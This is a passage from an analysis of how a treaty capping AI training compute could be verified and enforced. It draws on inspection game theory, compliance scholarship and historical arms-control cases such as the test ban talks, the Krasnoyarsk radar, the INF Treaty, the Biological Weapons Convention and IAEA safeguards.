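If A always inspects, B complies, and A seems to be wasting its money. If A then stops, B cheats and A has to start inspecting again. In the only equilibrium, A inspects and B cheats at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

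B's expected payoff from cheating is (1 − d)G − dL, where d is the chance that A catches it. B therefore complies if

d ≥ G/(G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 30, the detection probability must be at least 25%. If G rises to 100 and L stays at 30, it must be at least 77%, and A would have to raise L to 300 to bring the minimum back to 25%. The earlier thresholds of 50% at moderate stakes and 87.5% with a large prize come from the same formula.

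The rate of violations depends on A's side of the table. An inspection costs k and averts H if a violation is under way, so it is worth making only if the chance of a violation is above k/H. If violations are rarer than that, A inspects less and they increase. If they are more common, A inspects more and they fall. They settle at

violation rate = k/H.

If an inspection costs 1 and a violation does harm of 100, further inspections stop being worthwhile once the inspected party cheats 1% of the time. If the harm is 10,000, they stop being worthwhile at 0.01%. In this simple model, the efficient level of compliance is never quite full, but the efficient rate of violations approaches zero as the harm becomes catastrophic. The cost of an inspection should include the risk that inspectors learn secrets, as well as their salaries.

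A heavier penalty for B lets A inspect less often but does not reduce the violation rate, which depends only on A's costs. Spengler (2012) attributes this result to the political scientist George Tsebelis. The result holds only if A can relax its inspections whenever they seem unnecessary.

### Announcing the inspection rate

A can do better by giving up that freedom. Suppose G = 10 and L = 30, and A publicly commits to inspecting a random 25% of sites each month. B can then expect to gain nothing by cheating, and at 26% it would expect to lose. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that in games of this type, an inspector who can commit should choose the same inspection rate as it would without committing, and that the inspected party then always complies instead of occasionally cheating.

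Committing to an announced inspection rate cuts A's expected loss from k to k/4 per site per month. Without the commitment, k/4 of the loss comes from inspections and the rest from violations that A misses. With it, there are no violations, so only the inspection loss remains. If G is 100, the commitment is worth less because A has to inspect 77% of the time, but violations still fall to zero. This undermines the idea that an efficient agreement has to tolerate some cheating, because cheating persists in this model when the inspector can't make a credible promise.

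B has to be able to check the promise. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel or another randomising device with verifiable odds. A also has to keep inspecting even though its inspectors will never find anything if the policy works. A finance minister may reasonably question the expense, which is Buchanan's difficulty again. A treaty could reduce this difficulty by giving an inspectorate its own multi-year budget and choosing the sites by public draw on the morning of each inspection.

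Real inspectors also make mistakes. If an inspection catches only half of violations, then even inspecting every site every month gives a detection probability of 50%, which is enough when G is 10 but not when it is 100. False alarms make things worse. In Avenhaus's model, a state that complies still loses something when inspectors wrongly accuse it, so compliance becomes less attractive. If a false alarm costs B an amount F and happens to a complying B with probability α, the requirement rises to

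d ≥ (G + αF)/(G + L).

If a state gains G = 10 from an undetected violation, loses L = 30 if caught, and loses F = 10 from a false alarm, a false alarm rate of α = 20% raises the detection probability needed to deter a violation from 25% to 30%. Inspectors can usually miss fewer violations by accepting more false alarms. Avenhaus shows that inspectors can still induce compliance by choosing how sensitive their tests are and credibly announcing that choice.

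Avenhaus also has an example from Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors. In Avenhaus's model, the fines should just cover the cost. The real inspection rate was close to what the model recommends, but regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors could check anyone. Inspectors who need a visa, a flight and an escort to reach a data centre would have the same problem, so a nominal inspection rate of 25% would deter B less if B got two days' warning.

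### Violations that A can't average out

So far, we have treated harm as a loss that A can suffer, add up and compare with other losses. Suppose that B has 50 data centres, that the agreement lasts ten years, and that B decides each month whether to cheat at each site. B then makes 6,000 decisions. Let H be 1,000 times k, with G = 10 and L = 30 as before. Without a commitment, B cheats 0.1% of the time, or about six times in all. A inspects a quarter of the time and misses four or five of the six violations. A's total expected loss is 6,000k, the same as the cost of inspecting every site every month, so it has no reason to inspect more.

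That is sensible if H is the harm from a stolen shipment of chips. But if H is the harm from a training run that leaves A permanently behind, A can't suffer it four and a half times and weigh the total against the cost of more inspectors. A would care more about the chance of getting through ten years without a single missed violation, which here is about 1%. To raise that chance to 99% under the same rule, H would have to be about 450,000 times k. That may be reasonable. If an inspection costs $100,000, H would be $45 billion, and anyone who fears a catastrophe from AI would put the harm far higher. So with a large enough H, the efficiency argument supports something close to full compliance. It would be a mistake to estimate H from ordinary violations.

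Nobody knows H, however. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that H is 100k or 1,000,000k. The break-even violation rate is 1% in the first case and 0.0001% in the second. To find a single rate, A should average the harms. The expected harm is about 500,000k, so the break-even rate is about 0.0002%. Averaging the two rates instead would give about 0.5%, which is some 2,500 times too high. The worst plausible case almost entirely determines the break-even rate, and governments will disagree most about that case. If B thinks that H is 100k, it will regard A's demands for access as absurd or as a cover for spying.

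Some harms begin only at a threshold. A model slightly below the dangerous level might do no damage and one slightly above it a great deal, in which case a small violation does harm only if it crosses the threshold. If A knew where the threshold was, it could ignore all breaches below it. Since it doesn't know, it has to set the cap some way below the lowest plausible threshold and make sure that the breaches it tolerates don't use up the margin. If each 10% overrun becomes the new baseline, 25 of them raise the effective cap more than tenfold.

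Thresholds also help the inspector, because a violator may need several months of undetected cheating to reach one. Von Stengel's main example is the theft of nuclear material, where the thief gets the large reward only after stealing enough for a bomb. Suppose inspectors can make three surprise visits a year to a declared data centre, and each visit reveals any forbidden run in progress that month. If discovery ends the violation but brings no further penalty, von Stengel shows that inspectors should choose the three months at random, with every set of three equally likely. A run that needs one month then goes undetected with probability 75%, one that needs three months with probability 38%, and one that needs six months with probability 9%.

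| Months needed for the forbidden run | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of escaping three random visits in a year | 75% | 38% | 9% | 0% |

With three visits a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on ten thousand H100s can't avoid inspection, because it takes ten months and only nine months go without a visit. On a hundred thousand H100s, the same run takes about one month and usually avoids inspection. Three visits a year might therefore be enough for a small data centre but almost useless for a large one. *Timely inspection and deterrence* includes this concern in the inspection game as a "critical time", the longest that inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its purpose. For a training limit, a natural choice would be the breakout time minus the time needed to respond.

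### When tolerance itself causes cheating

A state may cheat on an AI agreement because it fears that the other side is about to. Thomas Schelling described a similar process in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where each of two sides considers a surprise attack mainly because it expects one from the other.

Gauthier's condition limits how much A can doubt B and still comply. At moderate stakes, A needs 50% confidence in B. This rises to 67% when the prize for cheating is large, and to about 95% when the victim faces ruin. In the last case, A will stop complying once it thinks the chance that B is cheating is above 5%. If monitoring is so expensive that k/H is 10%, a treaty that accepted that rate of cheating as efficient would not get 90% compliance for long. A would start cheating to protect itself, B would learn of it or guess it, and both would return to racing.

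Becker's damage term for a violation therefore has to include the harm from violations that others commit in response. A week without cameras is more likely to provoke such a response than an overrun that B reports, because it gives A reason to doubt B's intentions even if no forbidden run took place.

### The dispute over managed compliance

International lawyers and political scientists have argued for three decades over whether treaties depend on enforcement. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, because states negotiate terms that suit them, officials find it easier to follow an existing rule than to reconsider it repeatedly, and governments feel some obligation to keep promises. They argued that when a state falls short, it is usually because the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity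 to carry it out, or compliance takes time.

If this is right, punishment is mostly the wrong remedy. Chayes and Chayes preferred to manage breaches through reporting, consultation and technical help, and they judged a treaty by whether overall compliance was acceptable given the interests the treaty protects. They gave no figure for the acceptable level, which depends on the type of treaty, the context and the behaviour in question, and can change over time. Political scientists call their approach the managerial school.

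In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance is generally high and enforcement rare, but not that the lack of enforcement is harmless. States choose which treaties to sign, and many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes a state depart from what it would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement usually offers a larger reward for cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. On this view, easy compliance with shallow treaties is poor evidence of how well states will comply with deep ones.

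At the growth rate cited earlier, the largest training runs in 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all governments had agreed that year to a cap of 10²⁷, compliance would have been perfect for most of a year without inspectors, but the cap would have changed nothing. In the inspection game, G would have been close to zero. A cap of 10²⁵ would have required developers to give up runs they already knew how to do. G might then have been 100 rather than 10, which would raise the required detection probability from 25% to 77%.

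The enforcement school seems to be right about any cap strict enough to be worth having. But its claim is about deliberate cheating, and many breaches of a training limit would probably be accidental. Developers may disagree about whether a new model that starts from old weights counts as a new run, or how to add up computation spread over several sites. A country with a small civil service might fail to register its chips on time. Sanctions would be a strange response to any of these cases, and the methods that Chayes and Chayes recommend would suit them well. Those methods would be a poor response to a hundred thousand chips in an undeclared building, because that breach would be deliberate.

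Violations are hardest to handle when a cheat can present them as mistakes. If every late declaration leads only to a consultation, B can file late whenever it has something to hide. A reasonable compromise is to make the penalty depend on whether B grants access. B would avoid any penalty for a discrepancy if it admitted inspectors within, say, a week. If it refused, the penalty would follow automatically, even if A could not prove that B had cheated.

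### Breach at a price

Some lawyers think that a state should sometimes break a treaty. In contract law, a breach is efficient if the party that breaks the contract could fully compensate the other and still be better off. Eric Posner and Alan Sykes applied this idea to states in *Efficient Breach of International Law* (2011). Their main example is the World Trade Organization, where an injured state may eventually withdraw trade concessions roughly equal to the harm it suffers. The violator can then comply or accept the loss of those concessions, whichever costs it less.

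The payoffs from the previous section show why compensation rarely works for a training limit. At moderate stakes, a small overrun raises B's payoff by 0.04 and lowers A's by the same amount, leaving no surplus from which to compensate A. A decisive run raises B's payoff from 0.67 to 1 and lowers A's from 0.67 to 0. A loses twice what B gains, so B would not be willing to pay enough to cover the loss. Compensation in kind, such as letting A exceed the cap by the same amount, might restore the balance between the two. But it would double the number of runs above the cap, which would not reassure a third country worried about the systems themselves.

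Escape clauses are more promising. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied trade agreements whose members can't foresee the domestic pressure they will face. An industry may suddenly demand protection so strongly that its government would rather break the agreement than refuse. An escape clause lets that government suspend its obligations for a time and then return. Rosendorff and Milner found that such clauses can make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that using them carries a penalty. The penalty must be large enough to deter governments from claiming false emergencies, but small enough that a government in real difficulty will use the clause rather than leave or cheat.

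For a training limit, the emergency might be an epidemic for which B needs a larger biological model. Suppose the run is worth 0.20 to B and harms A by the usual 0.04. With a fee worth 0.10, perhaps a cut in B's later allowance, B would still gain 0.10 from the run, but it would lose by using the clause for an ordinary overrun worth 0.04. If the cut also benefits A by at least 0.04, neither side loses. The clause should require B to declare the run beforehand and carry it out under inspection, and should cap its size well below any level that the parties think decisive.

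*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) gives some support to this treatment of honest admissions. It models an inspector who wants another party both to maintain compliance and to report lapses voluntarily. The inspector does best by suspending periodic inspections while the other party is reporting that it is out of compliance. There is nothing left to discover, and the pause can reward the report. Under a training limit, A could suspend the routine search for a violation that B has already declared, but it should still monitor the size of the declared run, because B could admit a small breach to hide a larger one.

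An escape is also easier to undo in trade than in AI training. Most of the damage from a tariff stops when the government restores the old level, but B will still have the trained model after its emergency ends and it returns to the cap. An escape clause for a training limit would therefore have to specify who may keep the weights and what B may do with them, and A would need some way to check.

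## US–Soviet arms control: treaties with monitoring and a treaty without

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but they disagreed about how often foreign inspectors could visit. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and President Kennedy's government asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, the only kind that would have needed inspectors.

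Over the next sixty years, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed treaties with very different amounts of monitoring. Each side accused the other of breaches, and some of the accusations were true, but most of the treaties survived.

### Three inspections or seven

Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the air or under water from far away. An underground test mostly produces a tremor. According to the defence policy magazine War on the Rocks, seismologists in 1963 could not always tell one from an earthquake. The US government maintained that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT), but The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that advances in seismology had made the demand for inspections look unwarranted.

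The two figures came from years of haggling. In 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections and the Soviet Union three, according to a chronology in Time. Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send spies, but by February 1963 it was again talking of two or three. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* records American negotiators saying that the number should give every party confidence in the treaty. They could not use seismology to determine how much confidence was enough.

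Suppose, using invented numbers, that seismographs record 70 suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three inspections would then have a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 42% chance. In the inspection game, if cheating brings a gain G of 10 and getting caught brings a loss L of 30, deterrence requires a detection probability of 25%, so seven inspections are enough and three are not. If L is 90, the required probability falls to 10%, and three are enough. If G is 100 and L is 30, it rises to 77%, far more than seven inspections provide. Seismologists could estimate the number of unexplained tremors, but they could not measure what Khrushchev would gain from a secret test or lose if inspectors found it.

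The Soviet fear of spying had some basis. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, points out that data gathered to check compliance can also help to aim missiles. It traces the dispute back to 1946, when the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. American demands for inspection were not always sincere. In the arms talks that began in 1969, President Nixon told his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, to insist on inspections if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith later wrote that Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse. A government that demands full verification of an AI agreement may likewise be trying to avoid one.

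In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a compromise on the number of inspections. About 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and 35% in Kamchatka, remote areas in the far east with few military secrets. Wiesner thought that if Khrushchev kept his quota of three inspections a year for the whole country and allowed two more in the Kurils, the deterrent would be about as strong as with five inspections anywhere. He also proposed setting the quotas over five years, with 15 inspections for the whole country, at most four of them in any one year, and 10 for the Kurils, at most three in any one year. Moscow could then have claimed that it had conceded an average of only three a year countrywide, while Washington could have carried out seven in a single year.

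Wiesner's idea depended on most of the doubtful tremors coming from places where there was little to hide. AI would be harder, because A would have the most doubts about B's military data centres, where B also has the most secrets.

In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that excluded underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and signed a treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an oral history project on American diplomacy. They could move quickly because each side could monitor the remaining bans from outside the other's territory. But both kept developing weapons and together carried out more than a thousand further tests underground. An AI agreement could similarly limit only training runs too large to hide. This limit would be easy to monitor, but developers could continue with smaller runs.

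### From "adequate" to "effective" verification

*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2010), a report for the US Congress, explains that no arms control treaty is completely verifiable. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset any danger. They applied this standard to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements, which capped long-range missiles and were monitored mainly by satellites, radar and electronic surveillance.

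Officials in the Reagan administration thought this standard too weak. They believed that the Soviet Union would break rules even when this brought no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it seemed to accept such violations. They therefore asked for "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations that might need a political response. Their main example was the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

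Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, gave the best-known definition of effective verification, quoted in Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*. Under his definition, if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States had to detect this in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". This goes beyond the earlier breakout-time condition by requiring that the response work. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that monitoring should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Monitoring that met this standard would catch a state that repeatedly exceeded an AI training cap by 10%.

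Woolf finds that "adequate" and "effective" verification were much the same in practice. Nitze himself told senators in 1988 that he had high but not perfect confidence in the INF Treaty's monitoring. The disagreement was largely about how much a small advantage matters. According to SIPRI, "adequate" verification reflected the view that marginal changes are unimportant when both arsenals are already very large, while "effective" verification reflected the view that even marginal superiority, or the appearance of it, has value. SIPRI concluded from almost 40 years of experience that the only workable standard was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time.

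That conclusion came from a period when each side had thousands of nuclear warheads, so a few dozen hidden missiles could not have decided a war. It applies to AI only if a model trained somewhat above the cap gives a similarly small advantage.

### An accusation that turned out to be wrong

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990, and SIPRI notes that some of its verification provisions could not take effect before then. American analysts had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from distant seismographs.

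US analysts had worked out how a tremor's magnitude relates to an explosion's yield largely from tests in Nevada, where they knew the yields. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves with less loss than the rock in Nevada, so the same explosion looks larger there. Analysts had to subtract a correction from the measured magnitude, and they disagreed about its size. Suppose that magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. If the correction is too small by 0.2, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85, and a lawful test of 150 kilotons looks like one of 277 kilotons.

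Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, reports that six government agencies split evenly on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the Secretary of Defense thought it had, and State, Energy and the CIA disagreed. Reagan accused Moscow of a "likely" violation. In 1988 American scientists measured the yield of a test at Semipalatinsk directly, from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable. The result supported a larger correction, and President George H. W. Bush dropped the charge in 1990.

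Hafemeister thinks the administration made the charge partly to resist Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. Hafemeister had taken a side in the dispute, but the later measurements supported that side. The treaty came into force in December 1990.

A false accusation like this one weakens a state's reason to comply, as in Avenhaus's model. The remedy here was a single joint measurement. Before any dispute arose, parties to a training limit could similarly run a training job of known size in a declared data centre and compare that size with what the monitors recorded.

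### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior might help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found the Soviet Union building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory.

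In early 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty by building a radar. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty, but later announced that it would conclude no new agreement on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union had corrected the violation. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and his government agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted to build missile defences.

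Americans disagreed about how much the radar mattered. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* listed it among the most serious Soviet violations, which it said were often militarily significant. Hafemeister calls it a clear violation that would not have given the Soviet Union a significant capacity to shoot down American missiles. The two views are compatible if Hafemeister is judging the radar alone and the Heritage report is judging what might have followed. A single radar is little use without interceptors, but large radars take years to build, so they would be the earliest visible sign of a nationwide defence. The long construction time also gave the United States years to respond, so the violation easily passed Nitze's test.

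Reagan reacted more strongly over SALT, ending American observance of its limits on 27 May 1986. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* gives a continuing pattern of Soviet noncompliance as the main reason. The United States lost little by this, since the first SALT agreement on offensive weapons had expired and the Senate had never approved the second. Reagan left the ABM Treaty in place while pressing Moscow about the radar.

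### Small breaches and a large one under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It was the first arms control treaty to give inspectors extensive access to both countries' territory, including a permanent post outside one missile factory in each. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, able to carry 3,154 warheads, according to Hafemeister. The United States removed 856 warheads.

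A 1993 US government report listed six Soviet violations. For example, two missiles were still at a base after they should have left, and for ten days in March 1990 Soviet officials stopped inspectors from X-raying missiles as they left the factory. The officials objected to the American procedure and let the X-rays resume once the inspectors changed it. Hafemeister attributes most of the six violations to sloppiness and to disagreements about procedure in a complicated treaty. These cases fit Chayes and Chayes's account of noncompliance, and consultation resolved them without punishment.

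A more serious gap lay outside the Soviet Union. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping its SS-23s, missiles the treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. The United States had not known that East Germany had any. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria together held 72 undeclared SS-23s, equal to about 4% of all the missiles the Soviet Union had destroyed. Washington concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. Even so, it stayed in the treaty and went ahead with the next one, START, while pressing for the missiles' destruction. Hafemeister adds that American negotiators had never asked about missiles held by Soviet allies, partly because they did not want to discuss missiles that West Germany owned. A training limit could have a similar gap if both sides preferred not to discuss the chips their companies rent in allied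 countries.

The breach that ended the INF Treaty came after inspections had stopped. The treaty's terms ended them in May 2001, ten years after the last declared missiles were eliminated, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). American officials became aware of a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, some time after 2010, and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014. That month the House Armed Services Committee held a hearing titled *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty: After Detection—What?* (2014).

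Establishing the violation took years, partly because the treaty allowed some long-range tests. A state could test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher to a range beyond 500 kilometres if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, and then fired it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Either test could have been lawful on its own, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this, saying the missile's range was below the limit.

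By March 2017 Russia had begun to deploy the missile, as an American general confirmed in testimony cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). The United States considered new missiles of its own to bring Russia back into compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service. None of its efforts worked, and it withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

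American intelligence had therefore found the violation several years before deployment, which met the first half of Nitze's test. The United States failed the second half, because Russia kept the missile. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes". Withdrawal let the United States build the same kind of missile but took nothing away from Russia. A speaker at a U.S. House hearing argued that Russian violations were easier to expose and reverse inside the treaty than outside it. By 2019, though, the United States had been trying to do that inside the treaty for at least five years.

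The United States was more patient with New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, but both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The United States kept to them until the treaty expired in February 2026, according to NIPP (2026), an American policy institute critical of arms control. It could manage without inspections for a while because it still had its satellites and had learned a great deal from earlier visits, though those advantages fade as the other side's forces change.

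### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and states are supposed to resolve suspicions through consultation. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had limited military value, which made it easier to accept a ban it could not verify.

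The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that was nominally a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, working on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

An early clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some American scientists who later examined the Soviet explanation found it plausible. Foreign governments learned the programme's real extent only in October 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected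 to Britain. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and came away suspicious but without proof, and their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

No party left the convention over this, and it is still in force. For most of those years its members did not know how large the violation was, so the convention did not last because they had decided to tolerate it. Mutual suspicion may also have kept the programme going. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed that the Americans had stopped their own programme. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet violation and reassured Soviet officials about the United States.

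### Monitoring or the technology?

Monitoring alone may not explain why the missile treaties worked and the unmonitored biological convention failed, because missiles are also much easier to monitor than biological weapons. A missile silo has a distinctive appearance, whereas a fermenter, to use an example from War on the Rocks, may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied this problem across 24 military technologies. They examine how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which they call distinguishability, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which they call integration. If the uses are hard to tell apart, the parties need closer inspection to detect cheating. If the technology is widely used, close inspection reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

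| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: satellites could check the limits | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: limits with restricted inspections or none | Modern biotechnology, and satellites since about 1970: almost no verified limits |

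Arms control became easier or harder as technologies changed, even while the US–Soviet rivalry continued. In 1964 the two superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked for extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and used well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed. Civilian spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. Once they could manoeuvre close to other satellites, they could also attack them, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The third round failed in the same years that the two governments agreed on detailed inspections for the INF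 Treaty.

This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves, and only five fall into the worst category. Other things changed around 1970, including the quality of American reconnaissance satellites and the size of the Soviet arsenal, although Vaynman and Volpe point to a 1971 intelligence estimate that attributed the improvement to the rockets' appearance. Negotiations to add inspections to the biological convention failed partly for political reasons, including disputes over commercial confidentiality and export controls.

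Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest monitoring systems for nuclear treaties have had no known major failures, while weaker earlier systems had several. The older safeguards on civilian nuclear material repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. Better monitoring probably explains much of the improvement, since uranium did not become easier to distinguish in the meantime. But Baker counts only a few known attempts to evade the strongest systems, and undiscovered violations would not be in the record.

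The evidence best fits the view that the technology determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Satellites were enough to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, but even a visit to the right buildings did not settle whether the work there violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention therefore lacked inspectors partly because of the technology and partly because its members chose not to include them.

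### How AI chips compare with missiles

Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements on military AI to fail because military and civilian systems will look alike and AI will be used almost everywhere. Their argument is mainly about finished systems. The chips used for large training runs are easier to observe than those systems, and War on the Rocks places them between missile silos, which are easier to observe, and fermenters, which are harder.

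Like a missile force, a large cluster of chips needs a big, fixed installation. It uses a lot of power and needs cooling, and its most advanced components come from a few suppliers. An agreement could require new chips to be counted as they leave the factory, much as INF inspectors watched missiles leave theirs. States would have to reveal where their data centres are, but Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, which were at least as sensitive.

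A missile of a banned type, however, is itself a violation, so an inspector who finds one doesn't need to establish what it is for. An AI chip is legal under most proposals, so inspectors would have to determine whether its operator is using it for training, which a satellite cannot see. Developing a new missile also takes flight tests that other countries can track, whereas an AI developer can train and test a model inside a building. The Soviet Union could not restore the 1,846 missiles it destroyed in front of American inspectors, but a developer can restore deleted model weights if it has kept a copy.

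Cheating by a small percentage would be more dangerous with AI chips than it was with missiles. The undeclared SS-23s equalled about 4% of the missiles the Soviet Union destroyed, and the United States could tolerate them. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips were missing, those 200,000 or so chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, assuming they were in one cluster and ran at H100 speed and 40% utilisation. A rule that accepts a fixed percentage of missing hardware might therefore have been safe for missiles but unsafe for chips. The tolerance for chips would have to be an absolute number, derived from the shortest run A could detect and stop.

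Monitoring good enough to deter cheating may have to develop in stages. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for the long-range missiles that mattered more. He recommends starting with an incomplete monitoring system for AI that governments could expand quickly once they wanted to. Until then, if a cap were strict enough to make cheating attractive, the monitoring would be too weak to deter it.

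## The Iran nuclear deal: small breaches, warning time and sanctions

Inspectors can count missiles, but they have to measure uranium and plutonium, which factories handle as gas, powder and scrap. No measurement is exact, so a little material always seems to be missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay peaceful, therefore had to decide how much missing material matters and how soon its inspectors must notice it.

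The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 applied similar thinking to a whole country. Its limits gave other governments about a year's warning of any attempt to make the material for a bomb. The parties easily settled Iran's small breaches of 2016, but the deal fell apart after the United States left it in 2018, when inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

### How much missing material matters

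Diversion means taking nuclear material out of peaceful use. Any diversion breaks a state's agreement with the IAEA, but at each facility inspectors try to establish only that nobody has diverted a significant quantity. The IAEA defines this as roughly enough material that a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Inspectors also have a time limit for detecting a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

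| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Time limit for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 days to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either of these in used reactor fuel | as above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

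The time limits come from a 2001 IAEA glossary, which also gives target probabilities for detection. When inspectors check a state's accounts of its material, a "high" probability is 90% and a "low" one is 20%. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so that four cans make a significant quantity. Inspectors have to check 88 cans at random to have a 90% chance of noticing that four are missing or fake, and 11 to have a 20% chance. If the operator takes only one can, checking 88 will reveal it 44% of the time. The IAEA doesn't permit a state to take 2 kg of plutonium, but it doesn't design its inspections to be sure of noticing, so in practice it tolerates this margin.

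A state could try to stay within the margin by diverting a little nuclear material at a time. The IAEA counts small diversions together if they add up to a significant quantity within one accounting period, but inspections based on goals for individual facilities would not catch a state that took half that amount from each of two plants. The agency now also plans its inspections for each state as a whole, partly to close this gap.

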